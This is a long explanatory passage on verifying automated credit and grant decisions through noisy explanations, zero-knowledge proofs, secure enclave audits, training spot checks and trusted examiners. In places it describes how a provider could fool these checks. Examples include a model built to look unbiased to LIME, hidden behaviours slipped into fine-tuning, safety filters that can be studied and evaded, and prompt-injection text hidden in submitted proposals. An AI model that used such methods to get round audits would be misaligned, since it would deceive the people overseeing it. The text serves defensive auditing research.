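
Whether a private model's different reasons matter depends on which model made the decision. If the bank refused Dana with its private model, she needs that model's reasons, even if an ordinary model would have given others, because the CJEU asked for the procedure "actually applied". If the bank decided with an ordinary model but explained the decision with a private copy, it would have a serious problem, since the X-ray study suggests that the copy could reach the same answer for different reasons.

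### What repeated requests cost

When noise is added to each explanation separately, every new answer uses more of the privacy budget, and the simplest rule is to add up the epsilons. With one explanation at an epsilon of 1.2, an attacker can find at most 3.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. That limit rises to 11% after two explanations, 37% after three and 99% after four. The rising limit reflects an attacker's ability to average out the noise by asking the same question many times.

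When there are many answers, each with a small epsilon, adding the epsilons gives too pessimistic a bound on the total privacy loss. In the census experiment, Patel and colleagues allowed each explanation an epsilon of up to 0.01 and answered 1,500 requests from each of three separate groups of reference records. Simple addition gives a total epsilon of 15 per group. A tighter theorem lowers this to a little over 2 but adds a tiny δ.

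The bank can save some of its privacy budget by storing Dana's first answer and sending her the same one whenever she asks again. But if she gets her credit history corrected and asks for a new explanation, the bank has to compute a new answer, which uses more of the budget. Customers still have a right to an explanation after the budget runs out, and an outsider could use it up on purpose by sending in made-up applications. A bank that trains its model privately avoids this problem, provided that it doesn't use customers' records again to produce the explanations.

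### Contesting a randomised reason

Noise in Dana's letter would make it harder to contest the refusal. To keep the noise on each attribution to about two points, the bank would need an epsilon of 100 per number, which gives no privacy guarantee in practice. Even then, credit history would rank above card use in about one letter in seven, although card use counted for more. If Dana showed that a stated reason was false, the bank could blame the noise. An auditor who recomputed the explanation would also get different numbers from the ones she received. The bank would at least have to keep the exact values and the random numbers it added, and tell Dana how large the noise could be.

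The bank can avoid this by sending Dana the exact reasons and adding noise only to what it publishes or gives to others. For her letter, it would then need private training to protect the past borrowers and other measures to protect the model.

Randomness in training could help her, though. The bank could train again on the same files with fresh noise and check whether an equally good model would approve her.

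Randomly built trees can also produce reasons that a lender would not want to defend. Allana and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented example in which Carol wants a higher credit limit. The explanation is that she will not default because she is female, has paid on time for three months and had a bill below $434.50 two months ago. A forest that picks its inputs at random will use a customer's sex unless somebody removes it from the data.

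## Proving an explanation correct with zero-knowledge proofs

Noise can protect the past borrowers, but it does not help Dana check whether the bank refused her for the reasons in its letter. The bank keeps its model secret, so she has to trust its explanation. CK was in the same position when D&B gave her an explanation that did not match the assessment the phone company had used. A zero-knowledge proof would let Dana check the bank's explanation without seeing the model.

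### How a bank can make an explanation look harmless

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the conflict between bank and applicant that Bordt and colleagues described. When the model is secret, the bank can easily cheat. It can decide with one model and explain another, switch to a special model for certain applicants, or replace the model after a regulator has audited it.

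The bank can also keep the right model and tune the explanation method. LIME's result depends on how many altered copies of the application the software creates, how much they differ from the original and how much more weight the closest ones get. It also depends on chance, because the software draws the copies at random. Suppose LIME reports the five most important inputs, and Dana's neighbourhood comes fifth. The bank would rather not mention the neighbourhood, which may stand in for ethnicity, so it runs LIME again with fresh copies until the neighbourhood comes sixth and drops out of the letter. The letter is misleading even though every run followed the method.

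Dana could in theory catch this by collecting many decisions and explanations and looking for contradictions, but she has only one letter. Yadav and colleagues also cite work by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showing that such checks are hard even with many explanations.

### Commitments and proofs

The bank can lock in its model without publishing it. It runs the weights, together with a secret random number, through a public mathematical function and publishes the short result, called a commitment. The commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work back from it to the weights. It is also binding, meaning the bank cannot find other weights that give the same result, so the commitment no longer matches if the bank later changes even one weight. The bank has to publish the same commitment to everybody before the applications come in. Otherwise it could fit a model to Dana's case and commit to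 that.

Next, the bank has to convince Dana of a statement such as "We know weights that match our commitment, and with those weights the model refuses your application." Dana knows the commitment, her application and the refusal, but not the weights. A zero-knowledge proof of the statement has three properties:

- It is complete: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the proof passes Dana's check.
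- It is sound: if the statement is false, the bank has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes, however it cheats.
- It is zero-knowledge: Dana learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true, even if she breaks the rules.

It may seem odd that anyone can check a calculation without seeing the numbers in it. The model's calculation is a long series of additions and multiplications. The bank writes each one as an equation and commits to all the numbers in between. Let eⱼ be the amount by which equation j fails, which is zero if the bank did that step correctly. A random number r, drawn after the bank has committed, combines all N equations into one:

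e₁ + e₂·r + e₃·r² + … + e_N·r^(N−1) = 0

If every step is right, the sum is zero for any r, but if any step is wrong, it is a polynomial in r that is zero for at most N − 1 values. With a million equations and 2^124 possible values of r, a wrong calculation has less than a 1 in 2^104 chance of passing. Random masks hide the intermediate values while Dana's software checks the sum. Real systems add several more layers, mostly to keep the proof short.

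The proof's arithmetic uses only whole numbers, so the bank has to round the model's weights first. Functions such as exponentials are also awkward because they are not simple sums and products.

### How ExpProof proves a LIME explanation

Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof, a system that proves LIME explanations correct this way. To use it, Dana's bank would first do some one-time setup. It would publish its model's design (for example, the number of layers) and commit to the weights. It would also fix LIME's settings, by either publishing or committing to them, and commit to a secret random number, r_p.

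Dana then sends her application and her own random number, r_v. The software creates the altered copies from the outputs of Poseidon, a scrambling function keyed with the sum r_p + r_v. The bank chose r_p before it saw r_v, and Dana does not know r_p, so neither can control the copies. The proof covers this step, so the bank can no longer rerun LIME until it likes the result. It could still claim a technical fault and ask Dana for a new number, so she should be suspicious if it does.

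The bank runs the model on Dana's application and on every copy, and proves that each answer came from the committed weights. This prevents the bank from using a second model for explanations. LIME uses an exponential function to give close copies more influence, and the proof replaces that function with a lookup table.

LIME now has to find the weights w of its simple formula. ExpProof uses the version that minimises

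P(w) = (1/2n) · ‖Xw − y‖² + α · ‖w‖₁

where X holds the n altered copies, y the model's answers on them, and α sets a penalty that pushes the weights of unimportant inputs to zero. Finding the best w normally takes many rounds of small improvements, and proving every round would be very slow. Yadav and colleagues let the bank find w outside the proof, by any means it likes, and prove only that the result is good enough. For this they use a second formula, known as the dual:

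D(v) = −(n/2) · ‖v‖² − vᵀy

Here v is any list of n numbers for which every entry of Xᵀv lies between −α and α. For every such v, D(v) is at most P(w), whichever w the bank picks. So if P(w) is only slightly above D(v), it must also be close to its lowest possible value. The bank supplies a suitable v, and the proof shows that the duality gap, P(w) − D(v), is below a small limit ε.

Suppose there is one copy, one input and a single weight, with X = 1, y = 1 and α = 0.2. P is lowest at a weight of 0.8, where it equals 0.18. If the bank submits w = 0.79 with v = −0.2, then P is 0.18005, D is 0.18 and the gap is 0.00005. If it submits w = 0.3 to understate the input's influence, P is 0.305. No permitted v gives a D above 0.18, so the gap is at least 0.125 and the proof fails.

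Even with the limit, any weight between about 0.755 and 0.845 would pass in the toy case when ε is 0.001. If two inputs have nearly equal weights, a bank could probably choose which one ranks fifth and which sixth. A small, public ε restricts this freedom.

Finally, the proof shows that the explanation lists the largest weights. Dana receives the decision, the explanation and the proof, and her software checks the proof against the published commitments.

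### What it costs for a small model

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on data about census incomes (14 inputs), credit card customers (23 inputs) and German loan applicants (20 inputs). The models were neural networks with two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights, and random forests of five or six trees. The software used 300 altered copies per explanation and reported the top five inputs. The tests ran on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, without deliberately splitting the work among them.

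The paper also tests a variant, BorderLIME, for people who are far from the decision boundary. If the model refuses Dana's application and all 300 copies of it, LIME has no difference in outcomes to explain, so its answer is correct but uninformative. BorderLIME starts from her application and moves in small steps in several random directions until it reaches points where the decision changes. It then runs LIME around the nearest such point. The table gives the average resources required.

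| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

The paper's headline figures are at most 1.5 minutes to generate a proof, 0.12 seconds to check it and 13 KB for its size. These maximums cover only ordinary LIME on neural networks, and the forests and BorderLIME exceed them. Times and proof sizes hardly differed between datasets. At 1.17 minutes per letter, proofs for 1,000 refusals would keep the bank's server busy for about 19.5 hours. That seems manageable, and checking is quick enough for a phone. Dana would have to trust the checking software, which a regulator or a consumer group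 could supply.

An explanation of a real lender's model would take more computation to prove. The boosted trees and forests that Luo and colleagues attacked had 100 trees, not five or six. The 300 copies are also few. When Yadav and colleagues used 5,000, LIME's formula agreed better with the model, but they measured the proofs only for 300. The proof has to cover the model's answer on every copy, so 5,000 copies mean about 17 times as many answers to prove.

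Rounding the weights to four decimal places lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point. The bank would also have to use the rounded model to make its decisions. Otherwise it would refuse some applicants near the approval cutoff using the original model and give them a proof about the rounded one.

A counterfactual might take much less computation to prove, although ExpProof does not cover this. To show that the model would have approved Dana at 44% card use, the bank would only have to prove that the model refuses her real application and approves the altered one. Proving that no smaller change would have worked is harder, because the proof would have to cover every application in between.

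### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof does not reduce what the explanation leaks. Yadav and colleagues define confidentiality as leaking nothing about the model beyond what the prediction and the explanation already leak, or, in the terms used by Oksuz and colleagues, adding no marginal leakage. An outsider can still use the LIME weights to estimate a person's inputs, as Toma did, or to look for signs of who was in the training data. If the bank clips the weights or adds noise to prevent this, the proof has to cover those steps too. The bank could draw the noise the way ExpProof draws the altered copies, so that it could not choose noise that suits it and claim the noise was random.

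The proof also doesn't hide the record being explained, because anyone who checks it needs the application as well as the explanation. If Dana wants a journalist to confirm that her bank's proof is valid, she has to hand over her application.

A correct LIME result can also be a poor account of the decision. LIME fits a formula in which each input has its own separate effect. At Dana's bank, heavy card use and a short credit history are far worse together than the sum of their separate effects, which such a formula cannot express. ExpProof would prove that the bank computed the best simple formula, but not that the formula describes the model well. Yadav and colleagues measured this by comparing the formula's answers with the model's on 1,000 new points nearby, but the proof doesn't include this measurement. It could, but the bank would then have to prove 1,000 more answers.

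If BorderLIME's steps are too long, its search can jump over a boundary close to Dana and explain a more distant one. Yadav and colleagues chose the step length by testing six values on 50 cases, which does not guarantee that it is short enough for other cases.

The committed model may be built to deceive. In a well-known attack cited by Yadav and colleagues, Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminates against real applicants but appears unbiased on LIME's altered copies, which often look unlike real people. A bank could also train a single network to be biased and still produce innocuous explanations. If the bank commits to such a model in advance, every proof will pass. Yadav and colleagues state that ExpProof cannot prevent this.

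The proof also does not show that the bank used the committed model to decide Dana's case, only that this model refuses her. If the bank used a different model that also refuses her, the proof still passes, and she may spend months contesting reasons that played no part in the decision. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same point about language models, where a proof shows that the provider holds a matching calculation but not which computer ran what. The gap is much smaller if every applicant gets a proof, including those the bank approves, because the two models must then give every applicant the same decision, and it hardly matters which one the bank ran.

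Finally, the inputs may be false. The bank has recorded Dana's credit history as 14 months, and a valid proof will still confirm that the model refuses somebody with 14 months. But she needs the exact values that the bank fed into the model to check the proof, and when she sees the 14, she can tell that her file is missing an account. Seeing those values may be the most useful benefit of the proof for Dana, and the bank could give them to her without a proof.

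### Proofs about the whole model

Some of these gaps concern the model rather than a single letter, so the bank would have to prove something about the model as a whole. Accuracy is the simplest case. The bank runs the committed model on a set of test cases, then proves each answer and the number that are correct. Zhang and colleagues did this for decision trees in 2020. South and colleagues proposed in 2024 to prove benchmark scores in the same way, so that a company could publish a score for a secret model and others could verify it.

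A regulator would care more about fairness. FairProof, which Yadav published with Chowdhury, Boneh and Chaudhuri in 2024, lets the owner of a neural network prove a fairness property without disclosing the weights. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a bank could also use it for explanations, by proving once for each model how far an application can change before the decision might flip. That would give BorderLIME a safe step length.

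Such audits depend on the test cases. If the regulator supplies them, the bank learns what they are. If the bank supplies them, it can pick cases its model handles well, and the proof will confirm a high but meaningless score. It would be better for the regulator to choose at random from records that the bank committed to earlier. The bank could then prove the result without showing the regulator the records. A good score can also come from a model that saw the test cases during training.

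That last problem, like the model built to deceive, requires evidence about the training. In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked on audits that cover both the training data and the model without revealing either. In a proof of training, the bank commits to its 40,000 files and proves that running the declared procedure on them produces the committed weights. The bank could not add an undeclared goal to the training, such as "keep the explanations innocuous". The proof would still be valid if some of the files were wrong.

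Proofs of training are much harder than proofs of a single answer, because training runs through the data many times. *zkLLMPoT (2026)* estimates proving times for language models with up to 13 billion parameters by adding up timings of separate operations on artificial data, for a single text of 512 tokens. These estimates cover only a small piece of training, and the paper does not report a proof for a whole model.

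### What larger models cost

As recently as 2025, proofs for language models were too slow for almost any use. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a general-purpose compiler, presented by Chen and colleagues in 2025, needed about 2,646 seconds for each token of output from a model with 7 billion parameters. A faster system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds for one run of a model with 13 billion. The software library behind ExpProof can't handle models that large. In tests for *NanoZK* (2026), it ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine once the blocks of a language model were more than 512 numbers wide, compared with 16 for ExpProof's networks.

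The computation needed for proofs has since fallen a great deal. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), it is meant to let users check that a reply came from the model a developer claims to be running. FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one high-end GPU processes about 110 tokens a second. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

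*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the same month that proves whole replies, including every word and the choice of where to stop. By default, FlashProve proves only the next token after a text, which may be enough for a model that answers "approve" or "refuse". The table also includes zkLLM's results on a 7-billion-parameter model, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

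| System | Parameters | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run | 388 seconds | 183 KB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion in use | One token after a text of 1,024 | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | A text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MB | No |

Sable's proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge, which matters for a bank because each proof reveals a little about the numbers inside the calculation. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. A provider that advertises "cryptographic proofs" may therefore not be protecting its model. FlashProve's commitment also has a limit, but a much higher one of roughly 16 million requests.

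Proving an explanation multiplies the proving time and proof size, since LIME with 300 altered copies needs 300 proven answers. At FlashProve's speed, with 1,024 tokens per copy, that would take about 46 minutes on one GPU and produce 5.6 GB of proofs if the provider does not combine them. A provider could do this for a disputed case but not for every refusal. This is only an estimate, because FlashProve and Sable prove replies, not explanations. For a bank whose model has thirty inputs and a few hundred trees, the proving time and proof size should be far closer to ExpProof's.

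Both systems also replace the language model with a version that uses whole numbers, and the replacement does not always behave like the original. Solberg found that the two versions agreed on the most likely next word at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. A lender that decided with the original and proved with the replacement would sometimes be unable to prove an honest decision. Song points out that this failure leaks information, because whether the provider can produce a proof depends on the model's hidden numbers. An applicant who gets no proof could guess that her case was a close call.

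Song's alternative leaves the original model unchanged and proves only a random sample of the calculation, allowing for small rounding differences. This gives a weaker guarantee, so on the default settings a provider can skip just under half of the computing work, or replace just under half of the words in a reply, and still pass. If a language model wrote Dana's refusal letter, replacing that many words would be enough to change every reason in it. Lowering both limits to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times as much proving work. Song has tested the fast version mainly on small models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. The argument that this version hides everything it should is still incomplete.

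Mistakes in the software could undermine any of these guarantees. FlashProve's developers proved its main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast checker on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and somebody still has to manually review the code that generates the proofs.

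Proofs for large models still take so much computation that some researchers have given up on them for now. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for using secure enclaves instead in *Trusting What You Cannot See*.

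## Running audits inside secure enclaves

Whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof normally has to see all the data behind it. So if a regulator wants to try secret test cases on the bank's model, either the bank has to receive the test cases or the regulator has to receive the model. A secure enclave lets both keep their secrets. It is a sealed part of a computer where a program can work on data that nobody outside, including the computer's owner, can read.

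### What the hardware seals and what it signs

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory. A processor with an enclave sets aside part of the memory, encrypts it and blocks all other software from reading it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) notes that early enclaves had too little memory for most machine-learning models. Newer ones, such as Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, can hold a complete virtual machine.

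Outsiders also need to know which program is inside, and they find out through remote attestation. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes. It then signs a report with a secret key that the maker controls:

report = Sign(hash of the program, nonce, public key)

The nonce is a random number that the outsider has just sent. The program creates the public key after it starts, and the matching private key never leaves the enclave.

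*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks that an outsider makes on an enclave's report. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the hash must match that of the program the outsider expects, and the nonce must be the one the outsider sent, which rules out an old report. If the program's source code is public, anyone can compute the expected hash. The outsider can then encrypt data with the enclave's public key, and only that enclave can decrypt it. Two parties who distrust each other can both do this with the same enclave.

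This could have helped in CK's case. Suppose D&B sends an enclave its scoring formula, along with the records and scores of 3,000 other people. A short public program recalculates every score and releases only the number that match the scores D&B sent. CK would learn whether the formula produces those scores without seeing the formula or anyone else's data. D&B could still send invented scores, so the court would have to compare a sample of them with the scores D&B's customers had received.

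### Whom the outsider still has to trust

Relying on an audit run inside an enclave requires trusting the chip maker, because anyone who controls its signing keys can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. It also requires trusting whoever wrote the program or has read it carefully, because a hash doesn't show what a program does. The program could also leak data by accident. *TDXRay* (2026) includes Intel's response to research on how a malicious cloud company might infer data from an enclave. Intel said that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this.

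The outsider also has to trust whoever can physically reach the machine. In October 2025, university researchers showed that someone with physical access can defeat the enclaves in recent Intel and AMD processors. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both replied that their enclaves are not meant to withstand such attacks, and AMD plans no fix. The researchers also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), according to SecurityWeek. This matters for Dana because a bank that runs the enclave in its own building has both physical access and a motive to cheat, so somebody with no stake in the result should host the machine.

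AMD, in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), and Google Cloud, in its *Security bulletins*, announced fixes for flaws in their own software that could have let a machine's operator undermine an enclave. The attestation report can include the software version, so an outsider should also check that this version has the fixes.

### An audit that neither side can read

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for a provider that will not share its model and an auditor who will not share the test. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. An enclave then starts and publishes its attestation report. After checking the report, the provider sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The program in the enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the test or the model from tampering with the rest of the program. It releases one overall result, and the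 hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to that result. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.

The paper's pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the result. This is probably a slip, because the text describes a signature over all three. A real system would have to sign the result too, or the provider could publish a better score next to a genuine signature.

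An audit does little for customers if the provider then switches models. So in the last step, the model also answers customers from inside an enclave. The program compares the model's hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. Dana could use this record to show that the audited model gave the answer. ExpProof can't show this, because it proves only that the committed model would refuse her. The record still wouldn't show that the bank acted on the answer.

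Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (real user messages, some of which try to provoke offensive replies). The enclave had limited memory and could use only CPUs, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. The GPU in the table ran the uncompressed model.

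| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU answers correct | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% compared with the same number of ordinary cores. It cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a larger machine. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7, but that matches the price of the four cores without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 100-token reply takes 54 seconds. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

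Dana's bank would probably have much less overhead. A model with thirty inputs runs on ordinary processors anyway, so the 10% slowdown and the larger machine are better guides than the comparison with a GPU. The paper suggests that the method works for other kinds of model but tests it only on this one.

The results also show that a signed measurement can still be imprecise. The first three rows use the same compressed model, yet its MMLU score ranges from 48.6% to 52.6% because the model picks its words partly at random. If a regulator allowed at most 2% toxic replies, the model would fail in the enclave and pass on eight ordinary cores. A provider might block a bad result and ask for another run, but the auditor would notice because each run needs the test data again.

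Compression adds another difficulty because the audited model is smaller than the one customers use. A separate enclave program compresses the large model and signs a statement that the small one came from it. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the small model as a valid approximation for the large one. However, the signature only proves where the small model came from, and the two models scored 7.5 points apart on MMLU, though part of that gap comes from other settings. A provider that can fit the full model into the enclave should audit it directly.

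### A signed record for each applicant

Bicakci proposes applying the same idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rules secret, because applicants who knew them could tailor their proposals to the model instead of writing good ones. But applicants also have a right to contest their results. Bicakci has not built a prototype or measured how long an evaluation would take.

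The agency would publish the hashes of its approved model, scoring rules and instructions so that it could not quietly change them later. When a proposal arrived, software would record the file's hash, make a copy without any hidden text that an applicant might use to slip instructions to the model, and report anything suspicious. The model would score the cleaned copy inside an enclave, which would sign a bundle containing the hashes, the time and the full evaluation. A human panel would then make the funding decision.

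Anyone who has the bundle can check five things:

- a genuine enclave signed it;
- the enclave loaded the approved model, scoring rules and instructions;
- nobody changed the evaluation afterwards;
- the file that entered the process is the one the applicant submitted;
- the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than any complaint.

The model's parameters, the scoring rules and the intermediate calculations stay hidden. In Bicakci's diagram, the bundle goes to an independent auditor and the applicant receives a score report, so she could make these checks herself only if the agency also gave her the bundle.

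The cleaning step is the weakest part of the design because it happens outside the enclave. The enclave can show that it scored a particular cleaned version, but somebody has to clean the original again to confirm that the software did not drop a relevant paragraph. The agency also maintains the list of approved hashes. Bicakci calls this a conflict of interest and would prefer that an independent body maintain the list.

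The bundle includes the model's written reasons for its scores. The signature shows that the model wrote them and nobody edited them. It does not show that those reasons explain the scores, since a language model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer. The signature also doesn't cover the panel's decision, so an applicant could have a valid bundle and still not know why the panel turned her down.

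The design would help Dana less than a grant applicant, who writes the whole document that the model scores. Dana filled in a form, but the mistaken figure of 14 months came from the bank's own records, so a matching hash of her form would not reveal the mistake. The bundle would have to cover every value the model received, and Dana would have to be able to see those values. The log should also not contain plain hashes of short records like hers, because someone who knew most of her details could confirm a guess about the rest. Hashing each record together with a secret random number, as in a commitment, prevents this.

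### Checking that the training happened

A signed audit describes the finished model, but some problems start in training. Suppose Dana's bank pays a cloud company to fine-tune the company's secret language model on old customer letters. The company could skip half of the training, start from a cheaper model or add a hidden behaviour, and the bank would struggle to detect this from the model's answers. Jin and colleagues built a system called AFTUNE to catch such cheating.

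The enclave used to test AFTUNE had 16 GB of memory, too little for fine-tuning a large model. AFTUNE therefore lets the company train on GPUs as usual and uses the enclave afterwards for spot checks. It treats the training as a grid, with the model's layers down the side and the training steps along the top, and divides the grid into blocks, such as four layers by eight steps. During training, the company stores the numbers that cross the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the bank.

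After training, the bank chooses which blocks to check. The enclave loads a block, confirms that the stored numbers match the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. One block's output is the next block's input, so the checks form a chain that starts from the bank's own data and a hash of the base model that the company published before the contract. The bank has to keep its choice of blocks secret until it has all the hashes, or the company could limit its cheating to the unchecked blocks.

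With Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 training examples, AFTUNE lengthened training from 62.8 to 76.1 seconds and produced 146 GB of records. It lengthened training by 17% for Qwen3-14B. The enclave needed about 48 seconds to check each of the Llama run's 128 blocks, so checking all of them in sequence would take around 1.7 hours. Several enclaves could share the work.

Spot checks catch some kinds of cheating much better than others. If the company skips a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 87% of the time. If it replaces 10% of the training data, checking 20% of the blocks at random catches it only 36% of the time. Jin and colleagues raise this to 98% by checking 10% of all blocks, chosen only from those where data enters the model. There are only 16 such blocks, and the figures imply checking about 13 of them. If the company changes 10% of the parameters within a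 single block, checking half of all blocks catches it only half the time, and only a full check is certain to find it.

AFTUNE hides the company's model from the bank, but the company can still see the customers' letters because it trains on them outside the enclave.

The same method can check single answers. Recording the hidden states needed for a check made the two language models 4% to 15% slower, and checking an answer later took 6 to 27 seconds. This would suit complaints, because the bank would need the enclave only when somebody like Dana objects. However, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the original text from hidden states, so the bank would have to protect the stored ones like the applications themselves. Jin and colleagues also advise using at least 32-bit numbers for these checks, because with the 16-bit numbers they used by default, ordinary rounding errors could be as large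 as a deliberate change that altered the answer.

### Enclaves compared with proofs

Jin and colleagues rejected zero-knowledge proofs as too slow, citing a system that needed up to 15 minutes for one token from a model with 13 billion parameters. In April 2026 Bicakci also considered proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. Both judgements became outdated in November, when FlashProve produced proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. That model is far larger than any in these enclave studies, although commercial enclaves may hold bigger ones.

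Enclaves still add much less computing work. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, measured the time attestation adds for an AI assistant with a safety filter. Producing an attestation report took about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. Responses and filtering took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave, but the language models ran elsewhere, so this does not include the overhead of running a model inside one.

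| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 2.2 times the price on ordinary processors | About 72 times the GPU time for FlashProve |
| Largest model in these studies | 8 billion parameters run whole (compressed), 14 billion checked block by block | 400 billion parameters |
| Time to check | 5 milliseconds | 0.11 seconds for ExpProof on a small network, 17 seconds for FlashProve |
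| What it relies on | The chip maker, the site and the program | Mathematical assumptions and the proof software |
| Who can read the data | Nobody, if the enclave holds | Whoever produces the proof |

For Dana's letter, a proof looks like a better choice than an enclave. The bank already has her application and the model, so neither needs to be kept secret from it. With a proof, Dana would not have to trust the bank's hardware, and ExpProof needed only about a minute for a small network. An enclave is more useful when two parties each hold a secret, such as a regulator with test cases and a bank with a model. It also suits calculations that are too long to prove, such as training.

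Breaking into an enclave exposes everything inside, including the other party's secrets. With a proof, the data stay on the bank's computers, and the main danger is that a false proof is accepted. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can rely on whichever signature they trust. But each enclave would then hold a copy of the model and the test, so breaking into one would leak both.

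### The right program and the wrong question

Attestation shows which program ran, but the program's writer decides what it checks. An audit that reports only the model's average accuracy could pass a model that treats people with short credit histories badly. A better program for Dana might train twenty equally good models on the 40,000 files and report how many would approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues list this as one kind of evidence for overturning a decision, and nobody would have to hand over the files. None of these studies built such a program.

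An attestation can prove that the safety filter tested by Jin, Duan and colleagues ran on an answer, but the filter found only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. Its code has to be public for the proof to work, so a dishonest developer can study it and look for ways around it. The researchers warn against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety.

When an audit uses a secret test, outsiders cannot judge whether the test measures the right thing. The public log contains the test's hash, which shows that two models took the same test but not what the test measured. Outsiders have to rely on the regulator who agreed to the test.

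Attestation also doesn't show that the result is safe to release. Exact SHAP values for Dana's letter are the same whether the enclave or the bank computes them, so they reveal just as much about her application. Customers can also still copy an enclave-protected model from its answers, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody has to decide whether other people may see a result before it leaves the enclave.

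## Letting a trusted third party see the confidential material

Dana's bank could show everything to one person bound to secrecy. That person would read her file, run the model, compare the letter with what the model did, and report a conclusion: "The bank refused her because of a wrong figure for her credit history. With the right figure, its own model approves her." This would be enough for Dana to contest the refusal, and it would not disclose the model's weights or anyone else's data.

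A person can also notice things that nobody thought to check. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the model refuses somebody with a 14-month credit history, but an examiner who saw two surnames in Dana's file might ask whether the bank had searched under both. Dana and the bank both have to trust the examiner, though, so it matters who chose and paid that person.

### Who could look on Dana's behalf

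| Examiner | Who appoints and pays | What they see | What they can publish | What Dana can do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | The state | Whatever it demands from the bank | Its decision, without the secrets | Rely on its order, or challenge it in court |
| Court-appointed expert | The court appoints, and national rules decide who pays | What the court obtains from the bank | Usually nothing; the report goes to the court | Use it as evidence in her own case |
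| Vetted researcher | A regulator approves researchers, who find their own funding | Data from very large online platforms, for one project | Their findings, free of charge | Very little |
| Private auditor | Usually the bank | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | Very little |

In theory, the data protection authority is Dana's best option. She can complain for free, and the authority can order the bank to act. The GDPR also requires the authority's staff to keep confidential information secret even after they leave the job, under a provision that the CJEU cited in CK's case.

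CK's expert had the narrower task of telling the Vienna court what D&B should hand over. An expert could also recalculate other people's scores with D&B's formula, as the enclave would, and tell the court whether they match. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, EU law forbids experts to use or disclose what the court has marked as confidential. This duty continues after the case and ends only if a court finds that the information was not a trade secret or if the information becomes generally known. A court hearing a case like CK's would need a similar order under its national law. But Dana would have to go to court first, and CK's case took more than five years.

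An expert can help even without reaching a conclusion, as the Houston teachers' expert did by failing to reproduce their scores.

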